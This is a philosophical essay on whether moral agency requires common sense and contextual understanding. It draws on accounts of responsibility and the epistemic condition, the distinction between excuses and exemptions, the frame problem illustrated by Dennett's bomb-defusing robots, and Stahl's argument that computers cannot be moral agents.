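# Whether moral agency requires common sense and an understanding of context

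## What a moral agent is and what is in dispute

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Healthy adult humans are the standard example, but philosophers disagree about young children, people with certain mental disorders, dogs, companies and computer programs. Part of the disagreement is about how much a moral agent must understand. Some hold that a being must have ordinary knowledge of the world and a sense of its situation to act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for it. Others hold that it is enough to follow the right rules, or to behave well reliably.

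Suppose two parents leave their baby with a sitter for the evening. The baby is learning to fall asleep alone, so they tell her to put him down at seven and not to go back in if he cries. At half past seven his crying turns into choking. The sitter hears it but stays in the kitchen, and the baby ends the night in hospital. She did exactly what the parents told her, but almost anyone would think she should have gone in, because the parents had ordinary crying in mind and saw no need to say so.

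Whether it makes sense to blame the sitter depends on what sort of being she is. If she is sixteen and knows what choking sounds like, people will readily blame her. If she is the baby's six-year-old sister, they will blame the parents for leaving her in charge. If the "sitter" is a baby monitor that mutes all noise for the first hour, they will blame whoever designed it or switched it on. The baby comes to the same harm each time. To be blameworthy, the sitter may need to be able to tell choking from crying, foresee what will happen if she stays put, or see why a child's life matters more than a sleep routine. A being can have some of these abilities without the others.

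### Agents, patients and the standard conception

An agent is a being that can perform actions. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, gives the usual philosophical account that an action is behaviour that comes from the intentional states of a goal-directed being. Intentional states are states that are about something, such as beliefs, desires and fears. John drinks the milk because he fears that he is dehydrating and believes that milk will quench his thirst, so his drinking is an action. If he blinks because sand has got into his eye, that is not an action, because he has no reason for blinking. Dogs are a borderline case on this account, since Brey also ties action to rational thought. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts dogs as agents. He argues that dogs and people both do things, whereas a tree grows leaves without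 doing anything, but that only people can deliberate on reasons. Only some agents are therefore moral agents, and for Himma the difference relates to being accountable for one's behaviour.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Most writers assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but Semler leaves this open in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), because she sees no obvious reason why something without interests of its own could not act morally. Either way, whether a being is a moral patient and whether it is a moral agent are separate questions. Evidence that an animal suffers is a reason to treat it well, but it is little help in deciding whether to blame the animal for biting.

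As for what turns an agent into a moral agent, Brey concedes that no definition commands general agreement, but he finds the same features in most of them and calls the result the standard conception. A moral agent

- can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong;
- is a being from whom others expect adherence to moral standards;
- is morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences.

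In his example, a man finds a wallet, weighs moral and non-moral considerations, judges that he ought to hand the wallet to the police, forms the intention to do so, and acts on it. Other people expect this of him in the sense that they think he should do it, whether or not they predict that he will. If he keeps the wallet, they may blame him. Responsibility here is a relation between a person and her own conduct that makes it proper for others to hold her to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets aside the causal sense of the word, in which a storm can be responsible for damage, and the sense of a duty, such as a lawyer's to a client.

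Normal adults have all three features, and Brey treats the third as a corollary of the first two. On his account, others hold people responsible because people can act morally and are expected to. But he separates the features when he discusses machines. He is willing to assume that some artificial agents will be able to deliberate morally, and he thinks people already expect technology not to produce unethical results. He still doubts that such agents could be responsible, because they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain, and he suggests calling them "quasi-moral agents". If that is right, responsibility requires more than the other two features, and understanding may be part of what it requires.

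*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) reviews several other definitions, which differ in similar ways. Haksar defines moral agents as those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality. He adds that they are accountable, have duties and are open to praise and blame, but does not make clear whether a moral agent needs all of these or only some. Watson defines moral agency as competence, the ability to act effectively in moral matters to a significant extent. He also mentions self-government and answerability to others, but it is uncertain whether he means these as parts of moral agency or as aids to competence. Arpaly never quite defines the term, because her subject is how much praise or blame an agent earns by a particular act. Semler counts eight meanings in this small sample. Because the definitions vary, two philosophers can agree on every fact about a child and still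 disagree about whether the child is a moral agent.

Semler's solution is to distinguish two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent can do things that are morally right or wrong, and a *responsible* moral agent can also deserve blame for them. A deontic agent must act intentionally and have moral concepts, so toddlers do not qualify. A responsible agent must also have moral understanding and reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and act differently when the reasons differ. One of her examples is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who kills without intending to and knows, to some extent, that he has done something wrong.

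Semler's argument starts with individual acts, such as Kanav stealing a coworker's dog because someone forces him to. It would be unreasonable to blame him, but the theft is still wrong. So someone can do wrong without being responsible for it, and there could be beings for whom this is always the case. An opponent can reject the last step because Kanav is an adult who normally answers for what he does, and perhaps only such people can do wrong. Semler replies that this makes a simple capacity depend on a more sophisticated one, even when the agent is not using the sophisticated one. She also considers whether adults call a child's punch "wrong" only to teach the child. But adults also say it to each other when no child is listening, and apparently mean it. This reply is persuasive at least when the child is ten, and it allows for the possibility of beings that can do wrong but never deserve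 blame.

In the standard sense, a "moral agent" is a being that can be morally responsible for its actions. In an influential 2004 paper on artificial agents, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders use the term more broadly, for sources of morally good or bad action, whether or not they are responsible for it.

### What a moral agent might have to grasp

"Common sense" is at least as hard to define as "moral agent", but researchers in artificial intelligence have had practical reasons to try. McCarthy (1984), in *Definition of common sense for Kay Mills*, distinguished common sense knowledge from common sense ability. The knowledge covers events in time, the effects of actions, and physical objects and how people perceive them. Anyone with common sense knows, for example, that an egg has a shell, a white and a yolk, and what happens to it when it is hard boiled or falls on the floor. The ability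 is to use such knowledge together with what one observes. Brachman and Levesque (2021) emphasize ability, defining common sense as making effective use of everyday, experiential knowledge to reach ordinary practical goals.

Distinguishing common sense from contextual understanding helps with moral questions, since a person can know a great deal and fail to apply it. Common sense is the broad and mostly unstated knowledge of physical and social life that lets a person tell what matters in an ordinary situation. It includes knowing that babies can choke and that people who give instructions leave out the exceptions they think obvious. Contextual understanding is the ability to see which features of a particular situation bear on what to do, and how those features affect one another's importance.

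A person can have common sense and still misunderstand the context. A man who has promised to keep his sister's surprise party secret may know that a surprise party needs its guest, yet say nothing when she tells him that morning that she is about to leave for the weekend. He fails to see that the promise was there to protect the party and that his silence will now ruin it. A person can also understand context very well within her field but have little local common sense. A midwife who has just moved to a new country may judge every turn of a difficult birth correctly and still not know when it is rude to arrive on time for dinner.

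Consequence awareness means knowing, or being able to foresee, what one's act will probably bring about. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he had no idea what would happen to her, but he may still understand as well as anyone why it is wrong to hurt people. If instead he knew exactly what the button does but saw nothing in Mary's fall that counts against pressing it, he would have consequence awareness but lack moral understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* separates the question of whether blame requires awareness that one is doing wrong from the question of whether responsibility for consequences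 requires foreseeing them.

Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge similar new cases. Theories differ on what this grasp consists of, but it goes beyond arriving at the right answer. Semler imagines someone who recognises moral reasons, gives them weights and acts accordingly, perhaps by following a moral rulebook, without understanding any of it.

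Moral understanding also differs from the ability to notice what is going on. In another of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a quick path home that will injure a bystander or a longer one that will injure nobody. Identifying the bystander's injury as morally relevant is a separate step from treating it as a reason against the quick path. Someone else may be sure that causing pain counts against an act, and know why, but miss when this applies because they have trouble reading pain in a face. The sitter in the kitchen might have failed in either way, or not have known what choking sounds like, and anyone judging her would have to say which.

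### What "requires" can mean

In a review, Behdadi and Munthe call the debate over artificial moral agents conceptually confused and partly blame a stand-off between "standard" and "functionalist" conceptions of moral agency. Some of the confusion probably also comes from the word "requires", because the claim that moral agency requires common sense and an understanding of context can be true on one reading of that word and false on another.

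The claim that moral agency requires common sense can mean that a being without it will often do the wrong thing. This version is the easiest to defend, but it gives the least reason to deny that a being is a moral agent, because many people with poor judgement act badly and are still moral agents. The difficulty of picking out the few relevant facts in a situation from the countless irrelevant ones supports this version. So does the argument that no finite set of rules captures what morality requires, though those who think such a set exists dispute that argument. Neither side's case settles whether a being that lacks common sense is exempt from blame.

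The claim can also be about responsibility. The main support for it is that ignorance often excuses, together with the argument that nobody deserves praise or blame for an act without some grasp of why it is right or wrong. On a stronger version, a being without such understanding is not a source of moral action, so nothing it does is morally right or wrong. Floridi and Sanders argue against this stronger version. Even if they are right, they have not refuted the claim about responsibility, since they do not say that their artificial agents are responsible.

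It is also ambiguous whether moral agency requires having a capacity or using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a babysitter who knows that the infant in her care has an allergy but forgets and feeds her the wrong food. Many people would blame the babysitter, which suggests that responsibility does not always require awareness at the moment of acting. Philosophers disagree about this. The strict form of the argument from ignorance requires a conscious belief on each occasion, while looser forms require only that the agent could have known.

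A similar distinction separates excuses from exemptions. An excuse removes blame for one act, while an exemption frees a being from all blame because it lacks a capacity. If the sixteen-year-old did not hear the choking because a fire engine was passing, she has an excuse. A six-year-old in her place who is too young to grasp what is at stake has an exemption. The cases of children, psychopaths, autistic people and animals mostly test the claim about capacity. People who think the right behaviour is enough also challenge that claim, because they deny that a moral agent needs any understanding beyond a reliable pattern of conduct.

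Definitions of moral agency also differ in how much understanding they require. Semler reports that Wallach and Vallor require moral agents to have an integrated, embodied understanding of the whole of moral life, and she doubts that most humans have it. A requirement that most adults fail cannot be a requirement for moral agency in the standard sense, so a defensible definition has to require enough understanding and specify roughly how much that is. This causes no special difficulty for responsibility, because responsibility comes in degrees and teenagers can have some of it. But Semler argues that the ability to do wrong does not come in degrees. An act can be wrong in some respects and right in others, but a being either is or is not the kind of thing whose acts can be called wrong.

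The test cases bear on where the threshold lies. Tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots, also bear on degree, because they measure how often a system picks out the feature of a situation that ought to change its answer. These results are evidence about acting well, but a claim about responsibility needs a further premise about which capacities produce the answers and whether they are the ones responsibility requires.

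## Why responsibility seems to require knowing what one is doing

People have long accepted ignorance as an excuse. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that people praise and blame voluntary actions, but pardon and sometimes pity those who act involuntarily. On his account, an act is involuntary if done under compulsion or because of ignorance. He means ignorance of the particulars of the act: who is acting, what he is doing, what or whom he is doing it to, what instrument he is using, what end the act will serve, and how gently or violently he is doing it.

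Most of Aristotle's examples involve a single mistake. Merope, a queen in Greek legend, takes her own son for an enemy. A man who only wants to show how a catapult works fires it by accident. Someone thinks a sharp spear has a button on its point, or gives a man a drink to save him and kills him with it. These people know nearly everything about their situation, but their one mistake is enough to earn them pardon if they regret what they did. If they feel no regret, Aristotle says they acted neither voluntarily nor involuntarily.

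Aristotle does not pardon ignorance of what one ought to do. He thinks every wicked man is ignorant in that way, and that people blame wicked men for it. He also remarks that nobody could be ignorant of all the particulars of his action unless he were mad. He does not develop the point, but mistaking a sharp spear for a blunted one seems very different from not understanding one's situation at all.

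Even ignorance of the particulars does not always excuse. Aristotle says that a drunk man who does not know what he is doing acts *in* ignorance but not *because of* it, since the cause is the drink. A later passage in *The Complete Aristotle* mentions doubled penalties for drunkenness, because the man had the power not to get drunk. People also punish those who do not know a law that is easy to know, or who are ignorant through carelessness. In Book V of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle refuses to excuse mistakes that people make in ignorance when the cause is an emotion that is neither natural nor normal for humans.

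Responsibility must require more than knowing the particulars. Aristotle assumes that children and other animals act voluntarily, and uses this to argue that acts of anger or appetite are not involuntary. A dog that bites the postman is not mistaken about whom it is biting, so if it is not to blame, there must be some other reason.

### Four things to be aware of

A person is responsible for an act only if she knew what she was doing, or should have known. Philosophers call this requirement the epistemic condition. Most distinguish it from the control condition, which requires that she acted freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* mention some philosophers who treat knowledge as part of control, and a few who deny that there is a distinct epistemic condition.

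The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things that a person may have to be aware of to deserve blame: her act, its consequences, its moral significance and the alternatives to it. In the treadmill case from the previous section, John is aware that he is pressing a button, but to deserve blame he has to be aware of his act under a description that matters, such as starting a treadmill with Mary on it. If he knows what the button does but has not seen Mary, he still seems blameless.

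Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen to be responsible for Mary's broken arm. Zimmerman and Vargas think he must have believed that she would or might break her arm. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. This looser view is more plausible, because a man who drops bricks from a bridge should not escape blame for fracturing someone's skull just because he expected only to break windscreens. Most writers require only that John could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

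Awareness of moral significance can mean two things. To be responsible, John might have to believe that what he is doing is wrong, which philosophers call *de dicto* awareness. Or he might only need *de re* awareness, which means being aware of the features that make it wrong, such as the fact that it will hurt Mary, even if he doesn't think they make it wrong. If John grew up among people who think men may hurt women who threaten their pride, he could have *de re* awareness without *de dicto* awareness.

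The requirement about alternatives is the most doubtful of the four. Levy argues that people are blameworthy only if they believed they had other options and understood what those options meant. Sartorio replies that someone can be to blame even if she is sure she has no other option, as long as this belief does not interfere with her deliberation. For example, a man who lets a rival drown out of spite may believe he could not have reached him anyway. If that belief played no part in his decision to stay on the bank, it is hard to see why it should excuse him.

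"Awareness" here means something less than knowledge. In an example of Rosen's, Dorfman puts arsenic in his wife's tea, which he bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. He correctly believes that it is arsenic, but he does not know it, because he has no good reason for his belief. He is still as much to blame for her death as if he had known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this kind of case as one reason philosophers tend to describe awareness, and foresight too, as true belief.

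### The argument

The epistemic condition is about single acts. It takes a few more steps to reach a conclusion about what sort of being can be a moral agent:

1. A being is responsible for an act only if it was aware of the act, its consequences, its moral significance and its alternatives, or if others could reasonably have expected it to be.
2. A being can have such awareness, or others can reasonably expect it, only if the being has the capacity to read its situation and foresee the effects of what it does.
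3. A being without that capacity is exempt from blame altogether, and not merely excused for one act or another.
4. Moral agents are beings that can be responsible for what they do.

So moral agency requires the capacity to read one's situation and foresee the effects of what one does.

The argument concludes only that a moral agent must have this capacity, so an agent may still fail to use it or use it badly. The argument must also allow for people who temporarily lose the capacity. A man who is too drunk to tell a road from a pavement may be responsible for running someone over, because he could tell them apart when he started drinking. Premise 3 exempts only beings that lacked the capacity at every relevant time.

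### Forgetting, and the regress of ignorance

Without the words "or if others could reasonably have expected it to be", the first premise would excuse many people whom almost everyone blames. The philosopher George Sher describes a mother, Alessandra, who drives to school on a very hot day to pick up her children. She leaves the family's dog in the van, since the pick-up never takes long. But this time she spends several hours sorting out a complicated row about misbehaviour and punishment, and when she returns, the dog is unconscious from the heat.

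Alessandra seems to be to blame, yet she was never aware that she was leaving the dog to suffer. She had nothing against the dog, and she did nothing wrong in leaving it for what she thought would be a few minutes. Sher concludes that people can be responsible if they are aware of the relevant facts or if they should and could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position capacitarianism, because it bases blame on a capacity that the person had but did not use.

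Levy and Talbert distrust the intuition that Alessandra is to blame. They suggest that people see the bad outcome, wrongly infer that she cared too little, and blame her for that. But Murray and colleagues found that when ordinary people judged cases of forgetting, blame depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much the person seemed to care. This makes Levy and Talbert's explanation less likely, though it does not prove that ordinary people are right to blame Alessandra.

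Another way to explain blame for ignorance is to trace the ignorance to an earlier choice. Suppose John mistook the treadmill button for a light switch because, when he started work at the gym, he threw away the instruction booklet unread. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what she does later is wrong. John is then to blame for Mary's broken arm because he is to blame for not knowing what the button did.

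Zimmerman and Rosen argue that this kind of tracing leads to a regress. John is to blame for an act he did in ignorance only if he is to blame for the ignorance. People cannot choose what to believe, so he is to blame for the ignorance only if he is to blame for something he did that caused it, such as throwing away the booklet. But the same condition applies to that earlier act. If he took the booklet for an advertisement, he was unaware that he ought not to throw it away, so he is to blame for doing so only if he is to blame for an even earlier act that caused this ignorance.

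On their view, the search can end only with something John did while consciously believing that, all things considered, he should not do it. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Zimmerman suspects that ignorant wrongdoing seldom starts this way, and Rosen thinks it would be very hard to tell in a given case whether it did. If they are right, much ordinary blame is unjustified.

Rosen and Zimmerman also apply the argument to moral ignorance, where they disagree with Aristotle. Suppose John knowingly and intentionally hurts Mary, but grew up believing that men may do such things. Aristotle would blame him because he knows the particulars of his act and is ignorant only of what he ought to do. They would consider John blameless unless his belief results from a knowing failure, such as a deliberate refusal to question it.

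Most philosophers think the regress argument goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. One reply is that a person can be to blame for an act without having its wrongness in mind at the time. Zimmerman holds that a belief can play a part in a person's reasons only if she has it in mind. But someone who goes to the park for a break may also be going because she believes that it is pleasant and that her friends will be there, even if she is not thinking about either. Similarly, John may attack Mary despite believing that it is wrong, even if he is thinking only about how to avoid getting caught. Guerrero adds that someone who merely suspects that an act is wrong can be to blame for taking the risk.

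FitzPatrick stops the regress at a different point. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are permissibly aggressive. FitzPatrick blames Potter for his ignorance if it stems from arrogance, laziness or contempt for his critics, and if people could reasonably have expected him to learn better, even if he never realised that he was neglecting anything. Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect Potter to listen to his critics, because Potter thinks they are not worth listening to and sees no reason to change. This objection relies on a narrow idea of what one can reasonably expect of a person. People routinely expect the arrogant to listen, even when the arrogant don't agree that they should.

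A third group of philosophers think that blame depends on the quality of a person's will, the regard or disregard she shows for other people's interests. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for him even if she has never doubted that slavery is permissible, so they don't require her to believe that she is doing wrong. But most still require her to be aware of what she is doing and of its probable consequences, because it is hard to show contempt for someone by an act one does not know about. Angela Smith, an exception, thinks that someone who forgets a friend's birthday can deserve blame because forgetting can reveal too little concern. But it can reveal this only about someone who can understand that birthdays matter to friends.

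These disputes are mostly about how often ordinary people deserve blame, and much less about what sort of being can deserve it. Rosen and Zimmerman have the strictest view, since they require conscious awareness, and nobody can be consciously aware of something she lacks the capacity to grasp. Those who also accept unconscious beliefs still require the person to have formed them. Sher and the other capacitarians base blame on the capacity itself. So a philosopher can deny that responsibility requires awareness on every occasion and still accept that it requires the capacity for awareness.

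The capacitarians must explain what it is to have a capacity that one does not use. Sher says that Alessandra could have remembered the dog if she would have remembered it in a suitable range of similar situations. Levy replies that, with so much going on, she might have remembered it in very few of them. If one such situation is enough, then almost everyone could have remembered almost anything, and many people who seem blameless would be to blame. Clarke looks instead at how the person has done in the past, but a man with an excellent memory may often forget his mother's appointments because he does not care about them. This problem makes it hard to be sure whether Alessandra could have remembered the dog, but it matters less for the central argument, because a being that would not remember, notice or foresee anything relevant in any situation lacks the capacity, whatever the right range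 is.

### Reading a situation

The second premise is that the awareness that responsibility requires depends on a capacity to read situations and foresee effects. This is easiest to accept for awareness that others could reasonably have expected, because it makes no sense to expect a person to notice what she cannot. Clarke's list of the capacities that allow someone to know better includes remembering, thinking of relevant considerations, noticing features of one's situation, and appreciating their significance.

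Himma reaches a similar list from a different starting point. He reports that philosophers generally take moral agency to require two things, the capacity to choose one's acts freely and the knowledge of right and wrong. He then divides the second into four abilities. A moral agent must be able to

- understand moral concepts, such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible";
- grasp basic moral principles, such as the principle that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
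- identify the facts that make one rule relevant and another irrelevant;
- apply these rules correctly to the standard cases that give them their meaning.

He illustrates the ability to identify relevant facts with a person who must see that the rule against harm applies to pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger. The rule does not mention guns, so to apply it she has to notice that the gun is loaded and where it is pointing, and realise that these facts matter but the colour of the grip does not. Without this contextual understanding, a being could have every moral concept, recite every principle and agree that shooting innocent people is murder, and still pull the trigger because it did not see that this was a case of shooting someone.

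Himma does not list foresight separately, but his example depends on it, since the gun matters only because of what the bullet will do. He does not set a very high standard. He requires only a minimally adequate understanding of basic principles and standard cases, and most eight-year-olds know what happens when someone fires a loaded gun at a person's head. A person who meets this standard may still be poor at judging subtler matters, such as whether a colleague's joke is a cry for help. The next section discusses whether foresight of the kind in Himma's example requires common sense.

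The premise holds if the capacity includes learning from others, but it would be false if the capacity required a moral agent to work everything out alone. Suppose a visitor to a chemical plant knows nothing about chemistry, but an engineer warns him that opening the red valve will gas the people in the next room. If he opens it, he is to blame, even though he could not have worked out the effect himself. The warning does not replace the capacity, because he still has to recognise the valve she meant, remember the warning when he reaches for it, and see that it matters more than his curiosity.

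People who get their situation badly wrong also pose a difficulty. Zimmerman and Haji think that blame depends on what a person takes herself to be doing, so she can deserve it even for a harmless act. If the chemist had sold Dorfman sugar, they could still blame Dorfman for serving it. On this view, blame does not require an accurate grasp of the facts. But Dorfman would still understand what arsenic does and why it matters that his wife is going to drink the tea. His only mistake would be about what is in the packet, and he could still tell which considerations matter in the situation he thinks he is in. A being that could not do this for any situation, real or imagined, would not recognize any reasons that it could defy.

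### Excuses and exemptions

According to the third premise, a being that cannot understand its situation is exempt from blame, whereas a person who misunderstands it once is only excused. The standard account of this difference comes from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson argues that the feelings people have towards those they deal with, such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, respond to the good or ill will that others show. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way.

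Strawson divides the pleas that weaken resentment into two groups. The first, which philosophers call excuses, includes "He didn't know", "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed". These pleas change how the injured person sees the injury, but she still sees the one who caused it as a fully responsible agent from whom she can demand goodwill. The second group, called exemptions, includes "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic". These change how she sees the person himself. Strawson also puts "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently" in this group, as temporary cases.

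When people exempt someone, they tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, thinking about how to manage, treat or train him. They may pity, fear or even love him, but they cannot resent him, and they can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. One reason Strawson gives for this attitude, close to the central argument, is that a person may be unable to take part in ordinary relationships because his picture of reality is "pure fantasy" and in a sense he does not live in the real world. Such a person grasps none of the particulars, which Aristotle considered a sign of madness.

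Strawson points out that people can take the objective attitude toward normal adults too, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy or to escape the strain of dealing with them. A manager may decide to "handle" a difficult employee who is able to answer for himself. Taking this attitude toward someone therefore does not show that he lacks any capacity. If people do not resent a being, that is weak evidence that it is exempt from responsibility, and one has to ask what it can and cannot do.

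*Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022) draws attention to a little-known reply from 1995 in which Strawson lists what it means to act freely and, in the relevant sense, responsibly. Ideally, the agent knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light of his beliefs about the facts and his attitudes, including moral ones. This list largely overlaps with the epistemic condition. The word "ideally" allows for people like Alessandra, who can be responsible without meeting the full list.

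Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French version of an essay from 1987, explains the difference between excuses and exemptions in terms of a basic demand for goodwill. An excuse shows that a person met the demand despite appearances, whereas an exemption shows that the demand was not appropriate for that person. But Watson finds a gap in Strawson's account. If blame responds to ill will, it is not clear why people exempt a spiteful child or a hostile psychotic person from full blame, since both show ill will.

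Watson tries to fill the gap by treating exemptions as limits on when a moral demand is intelligible. Blaming someone is partly addressing a demand to him, which makes little sense if he cannot understand it. This supports the third premise. A person who misses one relevant fact can understand the complaint once someone points out the fact, and can reply that he did not know. But a being that cannot tell which facts matter, or what its acts bring about, will not understand the complaint no matter how often people repeat it.

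If the same idea extends to moral understanding, it would exempt from responsibility a person so evil that moral demands mean nothing to him. Wallace counts this among the most damaging problems for Strawson's theory, and *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) reports Watson's worry that extreme evil would become its own excuse. The central argument can avoid much of this problem if it requires only the capacity to grasp the facts of a situation. A torturer usually has that capacity, since he understands his situation and foresees what his victim will feel. The problem is harder to avoid if a moral agent must also be able to see that the victim's pain counts against what he is doing.

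Exemptions need not cover everything a being does. Watson describes them as temporary or permanent, and global or local. A four-year-old may be responsible to some extent for snatching his brother's toy, because he can see that his brother is crying and why, but not for flooding the flat below by leaving a tap running, because he does not know where the water goes. The third premise is therefore most plausible when applied to particular kinds of situation. Only a being that could not understand any situation would be exempt from everything. Courts face a similar question when they decide whether a defendant is insane or a child is old enough to be criminally responsible.

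### Whether moral agents must be able to be responsible

The last premise connects responsibility with moral agency. It is true by definition in the standard sense of "moral agent", but Himma also gives a reason for using the term that way. He argues that if a being has moral duties, then moral standards should guide its behaviour and others should evaluate it by those standards, and that a being subject to moral standards is accountable under them. It would follow that a being can do wrong only if it can answer for what it does.

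Semler separates moral agency from responsibility. On her view, a deontic agent can do wrong without being able to deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders separate the two more radically, since their moral agents need not have minds.

If Semler is right, the central argument is only about responsible moral agents, and its opponents can accept the first three premises and still say that a being that cannot be responsible is a moral agent. But her deontic agents have to act intentionally, so they also need some grasp of what they are doing. John does not intentionally start the treadmill when he presses what he thinks is a light switch. A being that never knew more about its acts than John knows at that moment could not intentionally hurt anyone. To intentionally hurt someone by starting the treadmill, it would have to be aware at least that someone was on the machine and that the button would start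 it.

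## Common sense and the problem of relevance

To foresee that Mary will fall, John needs to know only that she is standing on the treadmill and that the button starts it. But pressing the button also warms the motor, adds a fraction of a penny to the gym's electricity bill and makes a noise that carries to the changing rooms. It leaves countless other things unchanged, such as the colour of the walls. Almost none of this is relevant to whether John should press the button, and he can ignore it all without noticing that he is doing so. Researchers in artificial intelligence discovered how remarkable this ability is when they tried to write programs that could plan ahead.

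### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could prove that a plan would work. In one of their examples, a person phones a friend after looking up his number in the phone book. The proof failed because the premises did not rule out that the caller might lose his own telephone while looking up the number. McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that he would still have it. They called this kind of difficulty the frame problem.

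The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. But the rules imply only that the object is in the garden, since neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

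The programmer can add "frame axioms", which state what an action leaves unchanged, such as an object's colour when someone moves it. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so a program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms.

It would be much easier to have one general rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. But this rule has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, an object does change colour if someone moves it into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. Logicians have since developed systems in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved.

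These systems allow a program to handle an exception, but the program still has to detect it. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is and, if there was a spoon in the cup, its record of where the spoon is. It could check every stored fact after each movement, but if it had stored as many facts as a person knows, this would take far too long. Checking only the relevant facts would be quicker, but which facts are relevant depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that it can now reach the shelf underneath.

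Philosophers often use "frame problem" for this wider problem of relevance. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in a context. Jerry Fodor thinks the problem is hard because nothing can be ruled out in advance as irrelevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has decided to look for those words.

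### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known illustration of the problem is a story in Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but it does not realise that the bomb will come out with the battery, because it has no way to work out the side effects of its plan.

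Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its actions. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. Its deductions would have reached the bomb eventually, but R1D1 cannot tell which side effects matter.

The designers then build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, working through thousands of irrelevant implications, when the bomb goes off. R2D1 can identify what is relevant, but it has to consider each thing before ignoring it, whereas people leave most things out without considering them.

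Giving the robots more facts would not help. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It would then believe that the bomb has a 0.997 probability of staying on the moving wagon and that there is a 0.999996 probability of there being no live elephants in the room, and it would still have to find the one belief that matters. As he puts it, "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time.

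If there had been a sleeping child on the wagon instead of a battery, R1 would have killed the child while trying to save her, even though it knew every fact it needed to foresee this. A person who did the same in a panic might have an excuse, because she would normally have thought of the bomb. R1 would instead be exempt, because it never considers side effects. Its failure shows that a being can know all the relevant facts and still lack consequence awareness.

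Dennett thinks the problem applies to people as well as robots. When he makes a sandwich at midnight, he relies on knowing that the turkey will move with the plate when he carries it, and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. He never thinks about any of this, but he would behave differently if someone told him that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive. So he must be using a great deal of information about his situation, and he cannot discover how he does it by watching himself think.

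### Stahl's argument from information

Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, uses the problem of relevance to argue that computers cannot be moral agents, at least in their current form. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act morally, an agent needs information about its situation, the norms that apply and the probable results of its actions.
2. Information is data with meaning.
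3. Meaning comes from a shared world of practice, and an agent can grasp it only by taking part in that world.
4. Computers process data without taking part in that world, so they do not grasp what the data mean.
5. Therefore, computers lack the information that acting morally requires, and they cannot be moral agents.

Stahl gives the example of someone pushing an old lady off the pavement into the street. Whether this is wrong depends on whether the person did it to save her from a mad skater, because she asked, or because they wanted a lorry to hit her. It may also matter whether a bird startled them or they had taken drugs. The facts about such a situation are endless, and no algorithm can determine in advance which are relevant. Stahl thinks people can pick out the relevant facts because they are in the situation. He argues that computers cannot, because they don't understand what their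 data means.

The first premise is modest, and anyone who accepts the epistemic condition will probably accept it. The second is a textbook definition, and Stahl admits that it mostly replaces the question of what information is with the question of what meaning is. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which explains why computers miss the meaning of their data, and the fourth, which Stahl supports by claiming that computers cannot tell which data are relevant.

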